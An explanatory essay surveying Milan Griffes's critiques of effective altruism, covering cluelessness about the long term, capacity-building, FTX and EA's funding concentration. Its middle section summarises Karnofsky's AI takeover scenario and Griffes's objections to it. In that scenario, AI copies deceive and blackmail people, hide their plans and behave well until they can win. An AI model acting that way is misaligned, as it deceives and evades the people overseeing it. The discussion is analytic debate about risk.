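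Griffes replied in the comments, asking Buhler what alternatives he preferred. Buhler said he knew of none that escaped the problem. He thought the best candidate might be keeping the ship from being destroyed, but he had seen no convincing case that even this is good in the long run. He also found improving predictive power tempting, but said that for all we know it might turn out badly too. The works he cited include Friederich's *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (2025), which argues that serious attempts to shape the long-term future are inherently hard to predict and therefore prone to backfiring.

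Griffes then asked how Buhler decided where to put his own effort. Buhler said he wanted to help find other guidance for cases where ordinary consequentialism gives no answer. He also worked on reducing animal suffering in the short term, because he suspected that most plausible forms of such guidance would consider this quite good. He added that cluelessness can be a problem even in the short term, for example in working out the effects of fishing.

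Neither of Griffes's questions answers the objection, because a plan can lack support even if every rival plan lacks it too. But Buhler's answers show that taking the objection seriously can change what people work on. His reason for helping animals is that it reduces suffering now, which Griffes had said was not a sufficient reason.

Buhler's objection also exposes a tension in the series. Griffes had criticised charity rankings for counting visible effects and hoping the rest would not matter, but he proposes ranking projects by their main *known* effects on steering. He needs a reason to think these effects are a better guide to the far future than lives saved. The obvious reason is that steering capacity can help people with many different problems, including ones we can't name. This is plausible, but it depends on later people using that capacity well.

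### Would better-equipped successors do better?

DiGiovanni considers this kind of reasoning in his work on unawareness, where he calls such projects "capacity-building". In his June 2026 summary, he says that someone could accept his case against precise credences and best guesses and still think that some cautious preparatory work is justified. Such a person, he says, should do that work instead of many of the more popular projects, though he doubts that any of it is justified.

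History offers some evidence for capacity-building. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, imagined an effective altruist in 1800 who could not have foreseen our world but could have promoted peace, philosophical reflection, cooperative institutions and wisdom. Tomasik thinks this may have been close to the best available choice. Most of these goals would count as improving steering capacity.

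DiGiovanni accepts that this is evidence, but thinks it is weak. Promoting peace and reflection in 1800 would have helped through familiar social and economic processes, which may be a poor guide to a future shaped by superintelligent AI and the settlement of space. Even on Earth, the record looks worse if we include animals, since stable and prosperous societies went on to build factory farms. The example seems to support steering for people over a century or two, but Griffes needs it to hold for much longer and for everyone who matters morally.

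DiGiovanni also separates "high-footprint" capacity-building, such as growing a movement or spreading values, from "low-footprint" work, such as saving money or doing research and sharing it selectively. High-footprint projects affect many things besides their target. Building a movement around AI risk, for example, also draws attention to AI. On Griffes's list, governance reform and recruiting capable people have a high footprint, while much research on values and forecasting has a low one.

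DiGiovanni thinks low-footprint work can also go wrong. Someone who saves money for later might inspire others to do the same, leaving an urgent and valuable project without funds. Studying which projects are robust might make certain ideas more prominent in a person's mind and lead them to choose a worse project.

The commenter who wrote *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* in an August 2026 Forum discussion finds the second example strained. Learning is useful for almost any goal, and the commenter asks why impartial altruism would be so different. Being able to imagine learning going wrong does not show that trying to become less clueless is no better than doing something random. The commenter admits, though, that new information can sometimes widen the range of probabilities for people with imprecise credences, some of whom may even have to pay to avoid free information.

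Magnus Vinding defends capacity-building more directly. According to Aldred and Tremlett, his prize-winning essay favours research to refine our estimates and building flexible resources. In the discussion that followed, Vinding argued that much of the value of capacity lies in being able to act on considerations nobody has thought of yet, so unawareness would count in favour of building it. Griffes needs this argument, though Vinding said it required further development. DiGiovanni replied that the argument would not help if the unintended effects of building capacity were larger than the intended ones.

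That reply works best against projects with wide effects on the world. A forecasting researcher who shares results carefully has fewer ways to disrupt the world than a campaigner trying to redesign governments. So the debate gives some support to Griffes's tentative view that understanding what matters and improving foresight should come first, but less support to the rest of his list.

### Fallibilism and the capacity to correct errors

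The philosopher Richard Chappell rejects DiGiovanni's conclusion in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*. He accepts that it is often extremely difficult to tell what would be best, but distinguishes this from philosophical cluelessness, which he takes to mean that nobody could realistically reach a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigated. He thinks the claim that starting a nuclear war would be worse in prospect deserves more confidence than the claim that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true.

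Someone who agrees with Chappell can treat the map as incomplete, as Griffes does. But Chappell also suggests that actions that look good in the short run are more likely than not to be good in the long run, though with many exceptions. This principle weakens Griffes's ranking. If it is right, there is already some reason to expect saving a child's life to be good in the long run, and supporters of global health don't need a separate argument about steering.

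A critic in the comments imagined an "Anti-Richard" whose best guess is that nuclear war would be good, perhaps because the survivors would be more peaceful. The critic asked why anyone should trust one opaque judgement over the other. Chappell replied that no neutral procedure can settle such disputes, and that people must look at the claims and decide which are more credible. He said the same is true of trusting past experience as a guide to the future. But relying on past experience has worked in everyday life, whereas nobody has been able to check a judgement about the total consequences of an action.

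A participant in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) proposed something closer to steering capacity, arguing that if we can't reliably predict the future, we should put more effort into preserving our ability to correct our mistakes. That means listening to independent views, keeping disagreement visible, examining why errors happened, and checking whether the way we respond to errors also needs correcting.

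Like Griffes, the participant wants people to stay able to change course. But Griffes recommends steering capacity because he expects it to make the future go better, while the participant says that preserving the ability to correct errors does not necessarily have higher expected value. When another reader asked what the corrections were for, the participant answered that a model which deliberately leaves out relevant facts is a defective picture of reality, whatever its consequences. This answer doesn't require predicting that correction will do good, but it gives an altruist who cares only about consequences no reason to make sacrifices for the ability to correct errors.

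## What does he dispute about the AI focus and the EA community?

In 2018 Griffes recommended reducing existential risk and mentioned AI safety research as one way to do so. He returned to the subject on 2 June 2023 in *Some thoughts on "AI could defeat all of us combined"*, which discusses an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy. Griffes was grateful to Karnofsky for making the case clearly to sceptical readers, but thought Karnofsky took too much for granted.

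### Karnofsky's population of AIs

Karnofsky wanted to show that AIs could overpower humanity even if they were no cleverer than people. He assumes that around 2036 someone builds an AI that can do anything a human can do while working remotely from a computer. Based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that the computing power needed to train such a system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each.

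That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same machines, so their number might reach billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He says anyone who would worry about those people should worry about the AIs.

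He doesn't think people could count on switching off the servers. AIs might deceive, blackmail or make deals with people to get them to rent property, or trick a company into thinking its machines were doing ordinary work. From a few secure sites, the AIs could develop weapons and recruit more allies.

Karnofsky leaves aside whether AIs would want to do any of this. He asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", humans keep designing AIs that coordinate to try to overthrow humanity.

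### Could the AIs act as one?

Griffes thinks the argument depends heavily on this premise. Bribing officials, deploying military robots and protecting servers all seem to him to require a central strategist that keeps an accurate picture of the world and turns it into plans for the other AIs. He compares this strategist to an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, but with real geopolitics in place of the game. Hundreds of millions of systems with human-like skills don't automatically have such a strategist, any more than hundreds of millions of people do.

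Karnofsky states his premise openly, so Griffes's objection doesn't expose a mistake, but it does weaken the claim that human-level AI would be enough. If the AIs must coordinate far better than any human population ever has, the argument requires a superhuman ability. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plan, about 300 would reveal it on average. A defender of Karnofsky could reply that copies of one system are nearly identical, so they might all keep the secret or all give it away.

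Evidence that AIs can cooperate on tasks people assign them would only partly answer Griffes. A team of AI agents writing a large program, for example, has a goal that people chose and can test whether the parts fit together. AIs trying to seize power would have to settle on a goal that nobody had given them and hide it from the people watching, with no similar way to test whether their plan would work.

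### The "waking up" step

Griffes also thinks that many arguments about AI risk assume a moment of "waking up", when a system understands its situation well enough to start seeking power. He accepts that a future model could develop this awareness, but he objects that writers treat it as part of a general improvement in capabilities. Rob Bensinger, for instance, argues that, by default, developers will scale up the first AIs with broad scientific ability until those AIs understand their situation and could kill all humans if they wanted to. Joe Carlsmith breaks the argument for AI risk into six steps, the first of which combines three abilities: outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power, making and executing plans, and understanding what gaining power over people would involve.

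The complaint applies better to Bensinger than to Carlsmith, who at least defines each ability separately. Still, grouping the abilities into one step can hide a disagreement. Someone might give the first ability an 80% chance, the second 80% if the first arrives, and the third 50% if both do, which makes 32% for the whole step. The same person might say 70% if asked how likely "advanced AI" was. Splitting the step up can also mislead, because the three abilities may well develop together, and people who forget this will get too low a figure when they multiply the probabilities.

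Griffes wants answers to three questions:

- Which kinds of awareness and planning would an AI need to build a model of the world as good as the US military's, and to keep it up to date?
- What warning signs would appear as AIs got closer to having them?
- How plausible is it that further development of current methods will produce them?

Karnofsky had partly answered the question about warning signs. He expects some, but points out that people in civil wars and revolutions can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to act together. In his scenario, the AIs mostly behave well until they can win. That answer depends on the abilities Griffes is asking about, since each AI would have to understand that it should wait and recognise when the others were ready.

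In raising his questions, Griffes wrote that he was "not an AI risk skeptic" and was describing research he would like to understand better. The post scored 23 points and received no comments. Another short post by Griffes, *"AGI" considered harmful* (18 April 2025), scored 10 points and received one comment.

### Blindspots about AI and the long term

In the 2023 post, Griffes also describes how it feels to read about AI catastrophe. He noticed that he could agree with an argument while other parts of him were frightened or had serious objections, and that telling those parts to be quiet had not helped. He found it more helpful to sit still and feel the anxiety. He concluded that people who write about AI risk need to address more than readers' sense of what they ought to believe.

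This concern with states of mind also appears in the list of 22 possible blindspots that Griffes posted on Twitter in March 2022. Gavin Leech, another Forum member, reposted it with comments. In general, Griffes charged that EA takes some kinds of important feedback very well but "basically can't hear" others. One item on the list is that cluelessness severely challenges longtermism, which he had already argued at length. He gave much less support for most of the others.

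**Nuclear safety.** Griffes says that nuclear safety is as important as AI alignment, and that nuclear weapons may add to AI risk through "overhang". In discussions of AI, an overhang usually means an existing stock of something that a new system could exploit at once. He presumably means that a hostile AI would not have to build an arsenal if it could gain control of one. When a reader asked for more, Griffes pointed to a discussion elsewhere. The overhang is a plausible mechanism, but "as important" compares two long-run causes, and he had said in his series that people could hardly make such comparisons credibly.

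Griffes lists understanding valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, as an input to aligning AI. He doesn't argue for this in the list, though in October 2020 he had shared a link titled *How understanding valence could help make future AIs safer*. Better knowledge of valence could help people decide what a powerful AI should aim for. But it would not by itself make the AI adopt that aim, and a system that understood suffering perfectly might still be indifferent to it.

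**Mental health.** Griffes suggests that people whose mental health is far above the normal baseline would make better decisions and so reduce existential risk. When someone asked what EA could do apart from pivoting to existential risk, he answered that it should help people heal psychological wounds, coordinate and "see clearly". He thought the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on better thinking, had the right goal but an inadequate method. He gives no estimate of the effect, and its direction depends on whose mental health improves, since a calmer and more effective engineer might build a dangerous system sooner.

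**The Long Reflection.** Some longtermists hope for a Long Reflection, a long period in which humanity would work out what is valuable before making irreversible choices. Griffes says the paths to it are "most likely totalitarian". He links this to a point by the writer Ben Hoffman, a frequent critic of EA institutions, that seeking more responsibility means seeking more control over others and makes real cooperation harder. His reasoning is presumably that putting off every irreversible choice for centuries would require someone to stop each government and company that didn't want to wait. Griffes later added only that the investor Peter Thiel had touched on the point in an interview. This is a serious challenge to anyone who favours a Long Reflection, but Griffes doesn't compare totalitarian routes with voluntary ones such as treaties, which he would need to do to support "most likely".

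Griffes also thinks EA is right to want better decisions from governments and other institutions but has not faced the "radical political implications". In a comment, he explained that large organisations react to attempts to change them much as a body reacts to an infection. Almost every available reform that helps some people takes something from others, who may resist even without anyone directing them. His example is the conflict between the *New York Times* and Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. Griffes thinks the newspaper moved against the blog because the blog's growing influence felt threatening. He doesn't establish that motive, but his general argument is good. It also counts against his own 2018 proposal to improve governance, which said little about opposition.

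### Burnout, insiders and image

Much of the rest of the list concerns the movement itself. Griffes calls burnout and the lack of strong community institutions severe problems with large knock-on effects, and wants more investment in support for people in psychological crisis. He sees a worrying split between "elite EAs" in well-funded organisations and "plebeian EAs" outside them. He thinks EA attracts people with similar personalities, which may limit how widely its ideas can spread. He accuses Open Philanthropy and the careers charity 80,000 Hours of managing their image in ways that discourage internal criticism.

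Griffes had tried to measure the concentration of power in an earlier Forum post about how EA allocates its money. He supposed that Karnofsky was responsible for about 60% of Open Philanthropy's grant decisions, which would mean that Karnofsky decided where $157.4 million went in 2017, or 47.2% of all EA money. The 60% is a guess, and at 30% Karnofsky's share would fall to about 24%. The calculation also implies that Open Philanthropy supplied nearly four-fifths of all EA money, regardless of how many of its decisions Karnofsky made.

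Sempere (2024) later argued in *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism* that, with this concentration, someone short of money will naturally try to win over a small group of overworked grantmakers, and will burn out. He describes many ordinary members as "nerds" who do good work but are bad at competing for access, so he advises them to build something independent instead. His account supports Griffes's items on burnout and outsiders by giving a reason the two problems might occur together, although neither writer shows how common they are.

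Griffes also thought that nobody would sue people who followed that advice, but that insiders would discourage the project privately, shut its organisers out of online groups and publicly suggest that they merge with the existing movement. A reader responded with the example of Probably Good, a careers organisation that the community broadly supports even though it covers similar ground to 80,000 Hours. Griffes accepted it as "a reasonable counterexample", but noted that it served a different audience and had consulted 80,000 Hours on how to set up.

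The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 strengthened these complaints. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major EA donor who had funded the Future Fund, which made longtermist grants. Griffes quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who noted that hardly anyone at the fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself. Cowen therefore doubted that they could predict existential risks in far more complex systems.

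A reader objected that professional investors had missed the problem too. Griffes thought these investors were a poor benchmark because they were working in an overheated market, but another commenter replied that the investment firm Sequoia had more time and expertise than grant recipients did. Griffes then said he mainly blamed the senior figures who had mentored Bankman-Fried. The failure seems a fair reason to doubt how well those people judged a close ally. It is a much weaker reason to doubt Karnofsky's argument, which anyone can examine without trusting them. Griffes wanted EA organisations to pause outreach and new grant investigations and hold something like a truth and reconciliation process.

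### Leech's verdict

Leech considered Griffes a reliable source of very new ideas who, unlike most critics, knew the centre of the movement first-hand from working at GiveWell. Leech disagreed that EA was wrongly ignoring most of the items or making no progress on them, but he thought most deserved somewhat more attention.

He picked out four as important and neglected. These were the totalitarian risk in the Long Reflection, nuclear safety, burnout and psychological homogeneity. He was curious about mental health, falling fertility and the split between insiders and outsiders. He thought EA was right to ignore four others, or that Griffes was wrong about them:

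- virtue ethics and neo-Taoism as rivals to consequentialism
- the metaphysical implications of psychedelic experiences
- the charge that EA is too sympathetic to neoliberalism
- a theory that American politics has become a kind of role-play

He gave no separate verdict on cluelessness, valence or image management. Overall, he called it "a great hits-based list", meaning that its best items make up for its misses.

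Leech guessed that Griffes's disagreements had failed to get through mostly because of his style. He also thought Griffes's assumptions might be so far from his readers' that they could not easily follow him. He considered it important for the movement to bridge that gap.

### The posts of 2021

The explanation about style fits a group of posts that Griffes published in early 2021. According to the Forum's list of his posts, *Some preliminaries and a claim* appeared on 25 February and scored −36. In it, Griffes claimed that a cluster of organisations had jointly concluded that they could do enormous good without "tight feedback loops with reality", which let people see the results of their work soon enough to correct it. This is a natural worry for someone who believes that the most important effects of altruism arrive too late for anyone to observe.

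In *Feedback from where?*, posted on 11 March and scored at −15, Griffes (2021) responded to a comment by jimrandomh, who thought the claim could mean several things. As Griffes quotes him, jimrandomh agreed that the organisations could create better feedback loops and should make this a priority, but disagreed that they did worse than similar organisations. He was very confident that some of the criticised organisations had never explicitly concluded that feedback was unimportant, because he knew how their decision-makers thought. His comment separates a reasonable criticism from an accusation about what people had decided, which Griffes's wording had combined.

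*EA capital allocation is an inner ring* (Griffes, 2021), published on 19 March, received the lowest score, −57. Most of it is quotations from a 1944 talk in which C. S. Lewis warned students about the desire to belong to an exclusive circle and the fear of being left outside it. Griffes then says he has no space to explain how this works in EA and leaves it as "an exercise to the reader".

The most popular reply, with 69 points, said that Forum readers would welcome insightful criticism of how EA allocates its money, but that this post offered no argument. Another commenter, whose reply had 45 points, praised Griffes for raising power dynamics, which the commenter thought EA had a strong tendency to deny, but told him to cut the narrative, add evidence and a model, and make a recommendation. A moderator objected to the commenter's tone. Griffes called the advice "basically fair", but said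 the narrative served an important purpose and that he wanted people to think for themselves.

The next day, he tried to supply the missing argument in *Ben Hoffman & Holden Karnofsky* (2021), mostly by referring readers to Hoffman. Hoffman had asked why Good Ventures, a foundation that planned to give away about $10 billion on GiveWell's advice, had not fully funded GiveWell's top charities. Hoffman thought people defended the decision with explanations that were incomplete and contradicted each other. Griffes added that Karnofsky and others in the inner ring had come to say less in public and to take fewer people's opinions into account. He cited four posts about openness from 2007 to 2017 as evidence.

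One reader suggested a more innocent explanation, that Karnofsky had at first taken transparency too far, run into its drawbacks and settled on a moderate version. The reader was still waiting for concrete suggestions and advised Griffes to interview the people involved. This post ended with a score of zero. In November 2022 Griffes added a note to the posts saying that he had written them during a difficult period. He still agreed with the basic point but regretted some of the presentation.

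### A closed community or weak posts?

The votes are better evidence that the posts were weak. The posts that scored −36, −15 and −57 together drew 75 comments, so readers did engage with them. Several people who disliked the inner-ring post agreed with its subject or its aim. One reader was sympathetic to many of his points and had not been annoyed by the earlier posts, but found this one "actively annoying". Another listed four fundamental critiques of EA that the Forum had received well, including one about the difficulty of finding a job in the movement. Hoffman's criticism of GiveWell's funding had also appeared on the Forum, where staff from GiveWell and Open Philanthropy replied to it.

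The blogger behind *Ineffective Altruism* reports a similar experience in a Forum discussion, *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*. The blogger regularly gets invitations to speak at EA events and says that many readers, perhaps most, are effective altruists. They engage more with dense, rigorous criticism than with lighter pieces. But the blogger has also met some pushback and has at times been frightened.

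Votes can't measure that fear, because they only count reactions to published criticism. Some critics of EA write anonymously because they expect to lose jobs or funding if they speak openly. Griffes defended this practice, saying that anonymity can protect people from reprisals even if they don't want to join the inner circle. A community can reward a well-written critique on its public forum while people who depend on its largest funder keep quiet. To find out whether that happens in EA, someone would have to ask the people who didn't post.
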